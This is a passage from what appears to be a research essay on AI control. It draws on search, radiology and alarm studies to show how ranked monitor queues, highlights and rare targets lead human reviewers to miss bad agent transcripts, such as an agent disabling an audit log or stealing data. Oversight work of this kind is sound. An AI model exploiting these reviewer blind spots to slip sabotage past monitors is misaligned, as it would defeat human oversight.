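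In the cascade model, people read from the top and stop at the first item they click on. If r(i) is the appeal of the item at place i, then:

P(click at place i) = r(i) × (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(i − 1))

The chance of reaching an item now depends on the appeal of everything above it. The table compares the models for an invented list of five items, in which the second and fifth are equally appealing.

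| Place | Appeal | Looks, examination model | Clicks, examination model | Looks, cascade model | Clicks, cascade model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 12% | 28% | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 22% | 4% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |

Suppose that a dull item with an appeal of 10% replaces the second item. In the examination model, the fifth item still has a 24% chance of a click. In the cascade model, its chance rises from 11% to 24%, because fewer people stop before they reach it. If reviewers behaved as the cascade model describes, one striking false alarm near the top of a queue could keep them from reaching a bad transcript further down.

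Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, changed the order of results on a major search engine and recorded users' clicks to test four explanations of how position affects clicking. The simplest was that position has no effect. The second was that some users click on the first result whatever it is. The third was the examination model, in which attention falls steadily down the list. The fourth, the cascade model, best explained clicks near the top of the page.

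The cascade model did less well near the bottom of the list. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, attribute this mostly to its assumption that people click only once. In their sample of several million searches with at least one click, the average was 1.14 clicks per search, rising to 1.31 for the rarest queries. The model also doesn't account for people who give up partway down without clicking on anything.

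Both models help explain why a developer would learn little about position effects from a queue that is always sorted by score. Chapelle and Zhang point out that an analyst can separate the effect of an item's position from its appeal only if the same item sometimes appears in different positions. Otherwise, when escalations fall toward the bottom of the queue, the analyst can't tell whether reviewers lost interest or the lower transcripts were more benign.

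Even a fixed order provides some useful evidence when people depart from it. When a student skipped one result and clicked on a lower one, Joachims and colleagues inferred that the student preferred the lower result. In the first phase of the study, judges agreed with these inferences 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Similarly, if a reviewer passes over the third case in a queue and escalates the seventh, a developer could infer that the third case probably looked less suspicious, provided that the reviewer saw it.

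### Hotels and economics papers in random order

Laboratory studies of search are small, and participants know researchers are watching them. Some websites have shown lists in random order to ordinary users, which gives much larger samples. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, where some customers saw hotels in random order. The data set has 9.9 million observations, of which 4.5 million remained after Ursu removed unusable ones, such as those from searches with implausibly high room prices.

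INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports in *Do we really buy those 'Top-Rated' deals when we shop online* (2018) that hotels near the top of the list attracted more clicks. Once customers had opened a hotel's page, its place on the list had no direct effect on whether they booked it, so rank increased sales mainly by getting more people to look at the hotel.

That pattern would be fairly reassuring for oversight. If rank affects only which transcripts reviewers open, a developer can correct for it by making sure they open the right ones. However, people who click on the twentieth hotel may differ from those who click on the first. They may be more determined to book, or they may open a low-ranked hotel only if it looks unusually good. Either would raise bookings from low positions and could hide a tendency to think less of low-ranked hotels. A reviewer who has to open every case would not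 filter them in this way.

People booking a hotel also have a strong reason to judge carefully, since a bad choice wastes their money. They can easily compare price, photographs and location. A long transcript has fewer clear signs of quality, so a reviewer may rely more on the monitor's ranking.

The order of a list affects experts too. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied the weekly email in which the US National Bureau of Economic Research lists its new working papers. The order of the papers was essentially random, and many of the readers were professional economists. The first paper was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years. The effect also appeared when the analysis included only readers in academic institutions.

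The first paper's extra citations could come from extra readers rather than from economists thinking more highly of it. If 30% more people open a paper and the same share of them cite it, citations also rise by 30%. The similar increases in views and citations therefore fit the pattern in the hotel data, where order mostly affected what people opened. The last paper on the email also did better than the papers just above it, probably because some readers skipped to the end. Neither a steady loss of attention nor a simple cascade would predict this.

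### When earlier choices set the order

An order based on popularity can reinforce itself. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, MusicLab, where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The experimenters divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", so each world built up its own counts from the same starting point.

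In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, visitors who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Showing the counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger when the songs also appeared in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

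The experiment does not isolate the effect of order because the second version changed the layout as well as the ranking, and visitors could see the counts in both versions. They may have taken a high count as a sign that a song was good, while a high position made it easier to find.

A monitor's first ranking does not depend on popularity, but a review tool could create a similar loop if it moved a case up the queue each time a reviewer commented on it or marked it as interesting. Two equally suspicious transcripts could then end up far apart because one happened to get the first comment. Reviewers who can see each other's marks may also treat them as evidence. Five comments would then look like five independent opinions, even if the first had prompted the other four.

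### One good answer or every bad case

Most people in these experiments needed only one good answer. Guan and Cutrell's tasks each had one right result, and Expedia's customers usually needed one hotel. It often made sense for them to stop early, but a reviewer has to find every bad case.

This difference matters most for the cascade model. Guo and colleagues added to it a probability, λ, that a person keeps reading after a click. Setting λ to zero gives the original model. A reviewer who wants every bad case should have a λ of one, because finding a bad transcript is no reason to stop. At that value, everyone in the model who starts the list finishes it, so an item's position has no effect on whether they read it.

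People can also stop because they are tired, bored or short of time. Chapelle and Zhang's model includes a chance, γ, that a person who has not yet found what they want goes on to the next item. In a test on 58 million search sessions, a γ of 0.9 gave the best predictions. At that value, a reader who never stops after finding what they want has a 39% chance of reaching the tenth item and less than a 1% chance of reaching the fiftieth. A paid reviewer is surely more persistent than someone browsing the web, but even with a γ of 0.99 they would have only a 61% chance of reaching the fiftieth item.

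Whether reviewers must finish the list therefore matters more than whether they want to find everything. A team that has to open all 50 cases in a queue will open the last one whatever its rank, though rank might still affect how carefully anyone reads it. The search experiments are a better guide when reviewers face 10,000 flags and choose what to open. Readers of the economics email could open as many papers as they liked, and order still affected which ones they opened. Breast screening is closer to the 50-case queue, because readers have to examine every scan whatever the order, while workplace inspectors often depart from the ranked lists they receive.

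The tendency to trust a high rank does not depend on wanting only one answer. The Cornell students looked at both of the top results and still often chose the worse one. However, they had years of experience with a search engine whose first result was usually good. A reviewer whose top-ranked cases are nearly all false alarms could instead learn to dismiss them quickly. In the earlier example with one bad transcript in 1,000, only 2% of flags were correct. The search experiments do not show whether a high rank would make a reviewer of such a queue more or less suspicious.

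### Summaries above the results

Search engines increasingly put an AI-written summary, which Google calls an AI Overview, above the ranked list, much as a review tool may show a summary before the transcript. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined the web browsing of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

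People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The comparison is observational, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of search that produce Overviews. Longer queries and questions produce them more often, and people may have less need to visit a website after asking a simple question. Chapekis and colleagues controlled for query length, query form and differences between users, and still found roughly half the odds of a click when an Overview appeared. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches took place, so some pages may have changed by then.

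An experiment gives stronger evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group of 374, the extension removed any AI Overview before the page appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many dropped out or got around the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

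| Type of search | Clicks per search, Google as usual | Clicks per search, Overviews removed | Searches with no click, Google as usual | Searches with no click, Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |

The Overviews reduced clicks on outside websites by about 38%. A later article by Agarwal and Sen puts the reduction at 39.8%. The second row serves as a check, because the extension had nothing to remove on those pages, and the two groups behaved almost identically. More than 95% of participants in each group either noticed no change to their searches or were unsure, so they were probably not altering their behaviour to suit the experiment.

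Data on Wikipedia traffic are consistent with this. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses the introduction of Overviews in the United States as a natural experiment. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), exposure to Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States or arrive from other search engines, so the effect on searches that displayed an Overview is probably larger.

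The Overview's position seems to matter. Removing an Overview from the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing one from lower down made no difference. Google decides where to put each Overview, so this contrast may partly reflect different kinds of search. Removing an Overview from the top also moves every ordinary result up, so some of the extra clicks may come from better placement rather than the loss of a ready-made answer. An experiment that left an empty box in place of the Overview could separate the two effects.

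Participants who lost the Overviews rated their searches no worse than the others did. In their later article, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked through stayed on the websites for about as long with Overviews as without, which gives no sign that Overviews led people to read fewer sources more carefully. The experiment did not test what anyone had learned, so it does not show whether people with Overviews were worse informed.

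Reading less of the source is reasonable for many searches. Someone who asks when a shop closes has little reason to visit its website if the summary gives the right time. A transcript summary can also save a reviewer time, but a reviewer who reads less of the transcript is less likely to notice when the summary is wrong.

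## Experiments on marks, labels and rare targets

A monitor can also highlight and score the step where an agent switched off an audit log. Most experiments on this kind of help come from radiology, where software has marked possible tumours on scans for decades.

### What people miss outside the marks

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they looked for targets hidden in visual noise. Some saw marks from a simulated CAD system, which marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless lookalikes.

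In the first of two experiments, the marks showed where a target might be. People did better overall and looked at less of the image, but they missed unmarked targets more often than they missed similar targets when there were no marks. In the second experiment, the marks gave information about what an item was, and they did not improve performance. People again looked at less of the image but missed unmarked targets no more often than usual, so looking at less of an image does not always lead to more misses.

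Marks can also slow people down. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of people reading colon scans. With marks, readers looked at polyps sooner but spent longer on each scan.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of trained readers of breast X-rays. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with marks from detection software, and 19 others judged the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases contained cancer, and the software's output was wrong for half of those. When the software had left a cancer case unmarked, readers using it made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

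The two groups read the same cancers, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the gap. Differences between the readers might explain it, because the researchers recruited the second group later to help interpret the first group's results. The software also failed far more often than it would in a clinic, so the experiment shows how readers behave when it fails but not how many cancers they would miss in a year. A reviewer reading an agent's transcript could similarly miss the step where the agent copies a password if the monitor highlights the disabled log much earlier but not that step.

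Warnings help somewhat. Kunar and Watson (2023) found in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* that a mild warning about the software's failings made little difference, but that people made fewer errors on images with wrong marks when explicitly told not to use the marks. When cancers were rarer, this strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. In all three experiments, people still did worse when the marks were wrong.

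*Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people made worse decisions if they had been told how accurate the marks were. The study used 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a mass, and varied both the accuracy of the marks and whether people knew it.

People may find it hard to work out what the absence of a mark means. According to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took a system's false alarm rate into account when it reported cancer but not when it reported none, though the rate matters in both cases. Suppose a system catches 90% of cancers and its false alarm rate rises from 10% to 50%. It now clears far fewer healthy images, so an image it does clear is nearly twice as likely as before to contain a cancer.

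A developer could let reviewers read first and see the marks afterwards. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that US regulators require this order for mark-up software in radiology, although some researchers think it has drawbacks. The same paper cites studies suggesting that showing marks only when the reader asks for them helps when cancers are rare, but those studies did not directly compare the two ways of showing marks when cancers are rare.

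### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

A score for a whole item can mislead people even if they look at all of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

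| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI rating was right, so their accuracy on those cases would not have shown which radiologists could catch its mistakes. The experiment measured whether radiologists chose the right category, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. The AI system was also fictitious, and radiologists who had worked with a real one for months might have learned when to doubt it.

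Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI system had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called 63% normal without the marks and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from just 30 readings, so one or two unusual readers could account for much of the difference between groups.

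The two experiments also tested different mistakes. In the second, the AI system pointed to something specific that an expert could examine and dismiss, whereas a rating alone gives an expert nothing specific to check. A monitor that identifies the suspicious step may therefore be easier to correct than one that gives only a score, though no one has tested this with transcripts.

AI ratings can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their judgements after seeing the AI output. Those who changed a rating gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A reviewer's agreement with a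 score they have already seen is therefore not an independent second opinion.

### Missing things because they are rare

Even without marks or scores, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search displays somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after a long run of correct "nothing there" answers, people give up each search sooner.

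Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, thought that many misses of rare targets happened because people accidentally pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, birds and other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
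|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had evidently noticed many of the tools just after pressing the wrong key. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Transcript reviewers have minutes to decide and can usually reopen a case, so such slips should matter little for them.

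However, slips account for only part of the rare-target effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many attempts to remove the effect. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate it, and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet viewed did not reduce it.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays, and often asked them whether they had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. The evidence relies on self-reports, and the experimenters did not control when people's minds wandered. If the explanation is right, a tedious queue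 would cause misses even among reviewers who are in no hurry.

### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) is the best test with professionals. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Each case went to one radiologist. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and nobody reported noticing the added cases. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the share with cancer was 50%.

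The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though chance could explain that difference.

Part of the change may be that the radiologists called cases suspicious more readily. A reader who expects cancer in half of the cases will report doubtful ones they would otherwise let pass, which should raise both correct detections and false alarms. But if this were the only change, and suspicion followed a bell curve with the same spread for healthy and cancerous cases, false alarms would have risen to about 42%. They rose to only 27%, so the radiologists also seem to have become better at telling healthy cases from cancerous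 ones.

The laboratory setting could explain some of that improvement, because the radiologists there knew they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since a missed cancer in the clinic would seem to endanger a real patient. They also explain that comparing common and rare cancers in the same setting is impractical, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with rare cancers would need thousands of healthy cases.

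An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found that the share of diseased cases had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. The study measured accuracy as how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases across all possible cut-offs, which does not change if readers only become less willing to report doubtful cases. A later analysis of the same data found that readers' confidence ratings did shift with the share of diseased cases. Such a shift matters for oversight even if reviewers can still tell good transcripts from bad ones equally well, because a reviewer who needs more evidence before escalating will let more bad transcripts through.

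### Can a ranked queue counter the effect?

Ranking makes bad items more common in what people read. In the earlier example, 0.01% of the million transcripts were bad, but 62% of the top 50 were. The calculation assumed that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they open. If they missed 30%, as the radiologists did in the clinic, they would recognise about 22 of the 31 bad transcripts in the top 50. If the higher share of bad transcripts cut misses to 12%, they would recognise about 27. The size of this gain is a guess, since it assumes that people reading transcripts behave like people reading mammograms.

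The gain depends on bad items making up a large share of the queue. In the example where only 1 transcript in 1,000 was bad, about 2% of flags were correct, the same share as in Fleck and Mitroff's rarest condition. Reviewers of that queue could therefore expect little help.

People make the opposite error when targets are very common. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target, and people raised more false alarms. Similarly, a reviewer who has found nearly every transcript in a queue to be bad might escalate the occasional harmless one without much thought.

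The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of bad item that reviewers often see. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the other Ts. (Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage.) In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the more often a letter appeared in the added displays, the more their detection of it improved. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at items that resembled the common target, but did not inspect more items.

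Other experiments also find that people miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are common. In *How did I miss that?*, people looked for both specific objects and broader categories of object. When only a fifth of the targets were category targets, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. Some of this gap is because category targets are harder to find. When the two kinds were equally common, people still missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific objects.

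Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches by players of a smartphone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Part of the difference may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

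A queue full of crude sabotage might therefore make reviewers better at spotting crude sabotage but do little to help them spot a quiet data theft in the same queue. It does not help them find bad transcripts outside the queue. In the million-transcript example, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the transcripts below the top 50 are bad, so someone auditing a random sample of those would be working under the conditions in which people miss targets most often.

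### How earlier items change the standard for later ones

People rating documents are influenced by the ones they have just read. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate how relevant documents were to a topic. Participants began with highly relevant, moderately relevant or irrelevant documents, then all rated the same mixed set. Those who began with irrelevant documents gave the shared set higher scores on average.

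This seems to conflict with the rare-target effect. A run of harmless items made Scholer's participants more generous to the next document, whereas it makes people searching for a weapon or a tumour more likely to decide that nothing is there. A difference between the tasks may explain this. People searching for a T know exactly what counts as one, and experience changes only how likely they think it is to appear. People rating relevance have to decide what deserves a 3 out of 4, and the documents they have already seen help set that scale.

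Transcript reviewers judge matters of fact, such as whether an agent disabled a log, and matters of degree, such as how serious that was. A queue sorted by score shows the most flagrant cases first, so later cases could look milder than they are.

The monitor may be inconsistent in the same way. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found that language models judging documents in batches also shifted their scores depending on which documents came before. If a monitor scores several transcripts together, their order could affect which ones reach the review queue.

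### Responding to alarms that are often false

Psychologists have also studied alert fatigue in the laboratory. They call the habit of ignoring alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all of the alarms or almost none.

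Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms makes little sense if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted response, answering every alarm would be better.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that average response rates can give a false impression of matching. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true 10% to 90% of the time. The average response rate rose with reliability, much as matching would predict. But of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms,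 16 answered some of them, and 3 answered nearly all. A developer who looked only at a team's average response rate could miss that some reviewers had stopped opening flags.

In the second experiment, another 80 students could check each alarm before responding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their other task. Being able to check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. When only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. They were right less often when alarms were more reliable (82% when 70% were true and 87% when 90% were true), because they more often acted on those alarms without checking.

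In a third experiment, with 60 students, each check took about 14 seconds, nearly twice as long as before, and most students still checked. The fourth experiment added a third task, and the heavier workload did affect how students responded to alarms. Checking had already reduced the amount of other work students completed in the second experiment. Those whose alarms were mostly false, or true only half the time, completed about 61 orders for chemicals, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where checking was impossible.

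Reviewers can always check a flag by reading the transcript, so Manzey and colleagues' second experiment is closer to reviewers' work than Bliss and colleagues' experiment is. It suggests that low precision alone need not make people ignore flags. But the checks in that experiment took seconds and always gave the right answer, while reading a transcript may take an hour and still leave the reviewer unsure. At least 10% of alarms were true in all of these experiments, whereas fewer than 1% of the flags in the million-transcript example were correct. Records of alert systems in daily use are better evidence of how people respond to so many false alarms over months, with real work waiting.

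### From pictures to long transcripts

Paavola and Moore (2025) point out in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* that standard search experiments use still displays that people view for about two seconds each. Radiologists take longer, but they too can usually see a whole image at once and notice something odd at the edge of their vision. Most of a long transcript is off the screen at any moment, so if a highlight leads a reviewer to skip the rest, the reviewer won't notice anything odd there. This could make highlights more harmful in text than in images. They could also do less harm, since a reviewer may have to read many unmarked steps to understand the marked one.

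Someone looking for a tool or a letter T knows when they have found it. But a reviewer may read every line in which an agent changes a setting and still not see that the changes together disable a safety check. Eye tracking could not identify this kind of miss, because the reviewer would have looked at all the evidence. An agent's transcript may well also contain the agent's own explanation of why its actions are harmless, and experiments with pictures cannot show how people respond to such an explanation.

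## Clinical trials and natural experiments on triage

Hospitals already use AI scores to decide which scans radiologists read first and how many people read each one. Their records and trials show whether urgent cases get attention sooner, but much less about the cases the AI missed.

### Moving suspected bleeds up the worklist

Bleeding inside the skull needs quick treatment, and software can flag a suspected bleed within minutes of a head scan. *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (Wismüller and Stockmaster, 2020) tested such flags for two weeks at a large American hospital. The software detected a bleed in 122 of 620 scans, and the trial hid each flag with 50% probability. Radiologists could not tell a hidden flag from a negative result. They reported the 66 scans with a visible flag after an average of 73 minutes, and the 56 with a hidden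 flag after an average of 132 minutes.

The evidence is weaker than the gap suggests because the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 143 and 193 minutes. Wismüller and Stockmaster also used a one-sided test, which checks only whether flags speed up reports. A two-sided test on the same figures would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Flagging a scan may do little to shorten its wait if the scan doesn't move up the list. *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (Bhalla and O'Connor, 2021) comments on a study by O'Neill and colleagues that introduced flags for bleeds in three steps. The software first showed flags in a pop-up window on a side screen, then marked the scans in the worklist, and finally allowed marked scans to move up the list. The first two steps had no effect on waiting times. After the third, flagged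 scans waited 12 minutes and unflagged scans 15.5, adjusted for queue length. Scans ordered as routine benefited most.

In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) also found that the benefit depended on how long a scan would otherwise have waited. The software both flagged scans and moved them up the list.

| Patients | Average minutes until opened, not flagged | Average minutes until opened, flagged | Median, not flagged | Median, flagged |
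|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 85 | 72 | 16 | 14 |
| Inpatients | 390 | 352 | 298 | 298 |
| Outpatients | 674 | 70 | 326 | 35 |

The difference for emergency patients could easily be due to chance. Radiologists open most of those scans within minutes, which leaves little time to save. For inpatients, the median wait was the same with and without a flag, so flags may have shortened some very long waits without changing the typical one. Flagged patients were also sicker on average than unflagged ones, and their doctors may have asked for the results sooner.

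The largest time saving for bleeds comes from *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018). Over about three months, the software upgraded 94 of 347 routine head scans to urgent. Radiologists interpreted the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the others after 512. These medians come from different scans in the same period, although a later review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, describes them as a reduction from 512 minutes to 19. The difference is probably still a fair guide to the time saved, since the upgraded scans would otherwise have waited in the routine queue.

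Radiologists found a bleed in 60 of the 94 upgraded scans. A specialist who didn't know the study's purpose re-read the other 34, the apparent false alarms, and found a probable bleed in four. A developer who calculates a monitor's precision from reviewers' verdicts will likewise count some of the reviewers' mistakes as the monitor's.

### Busy hours and quiet hours

Studies of software that flags blood clots in the lungs disagree about whether it saves time. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) suggests that differences in workload explain much of the disagreement. After one American hospital began using the software, the average time to report a scan with a clot fell from 69 to 47 minutes during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 45 to 42 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

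A new scan of any type arrived about every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, and each took about 6 minutes to read. Three radiologists would therefore be busy about 94% of the time in working hours and 64% of the time otherwise. When reviewers have time to spare, they read most scans soon after they arrive, whatever their place in the list.

A queueing model with three radiologists predicted savings of 30 minutes and 2 minutes, close to the observed savings. However, the hospital usually had three or four radiologists available, and with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours. Thompson and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the scans because they were recorded as ending after the report. Most of the period with the software fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed how the hospital worked.

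Another before-and-after study, by Batra and colleagues, measured waiting and reading times separately. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the average wait for scans with a lung clot fell from 33 to 21 minutes, while reading took about 26 minutes both before and after. During regular hours, the wait fell only for scans with routine priority. The unchanged reading time is some evidence that radiologists did not slow down for scans at the top of the list, a condition that queueing laws such as Kleinrock's require.

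AI triage can save days where there is a backlog. Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis*, studied routine chest scans of cancer patients, about 1 in 80 of which happened to show a lung clot. The median time to detect a clot and notify someone was more than five days in the normal workflow, about three and a half days when people sorted the scans by hand, and 87 minutes with the AI system. Radiologists also missed fewer clots with the system (1 of 38) than without it (47 of 105). The rare-target effect may have contributed to the misses without the system, since these scans had been ordered for other reasons.

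Not every hospital saw a benefit. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes an evaluation at the University of Alabama at Birmingham with nearly 10,000 head scans. After the software was introduced, radiologists detected bleeds less accurately and took longer on average to report the scans that showed one. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* reports on another evaluation from the university, in which flags for lung clots shortened waits but improved neither accuracy nor the total time to a report.

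Reviewers of AI transcripts probably resemble staff at the busiest of these hospitals, since a developer may have hundreds of flagged transcripts for every one that people can read. Ranking should then matter a great deal for the transcripts at the top, but it would help little if a team could quickly read its whole queue.

### Patients whose illness the software missed

Few studies have measured how much longer sick patients wait when triage software misses their illness and moves others ahead of them. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), a systematic review, found two studies of software that sorted scans for brain bleeds before anyone read them, and neither examined delays to scans the software did not flag.

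Arbabshirani and colleagues' software caught 70% of the bleeds, which implies that about 26 stayed in the routine queue, where the median wait was more than eight hours. A similar calculation implies that the software in Ginat's study missed at least 200. These patients would have waited a long time without the software too, so sorting harmed them only through the extra delay, which nobody recorded.

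A simulation gives some idea of its size. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) used arrival and reporting times from a German university hospital to simulate about a million chest X-rays. An AI system sorted them by urgency, with a collapsed lung as the most urgent finding. The table shows the time until a report, in minutes.

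| Order of reading | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 80 | 890 | 80 |
| Sorted, with few false alarms | 36 | 1,178 | 114 |
| Sorted, with few misses | 37 | 1,293 | 102 |
| Sorted, with few false alarms and a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 |

Sorting more than halved the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung but lengthened the longest wait by almost five hours. Lowering the cut-off so that the AI caught 95% of collapsed lungs instead of 82% did not shorten the longest wait, probably because the patients it still missed had more false alarms ahead of them. Setting a maximum wait, after which an X-ray moved to the front, removed most of the extra delay and raised the average only slightly.

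A maximum wait works only if reviewers can keep up overall, as the simulated radiologists did by clearing the list once a day. In the earlier example with 10,089 flags for every 50 readings, nearly every flagged transcript would reach the maximum wait, so the queue would go back to something like first come, first served.

### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

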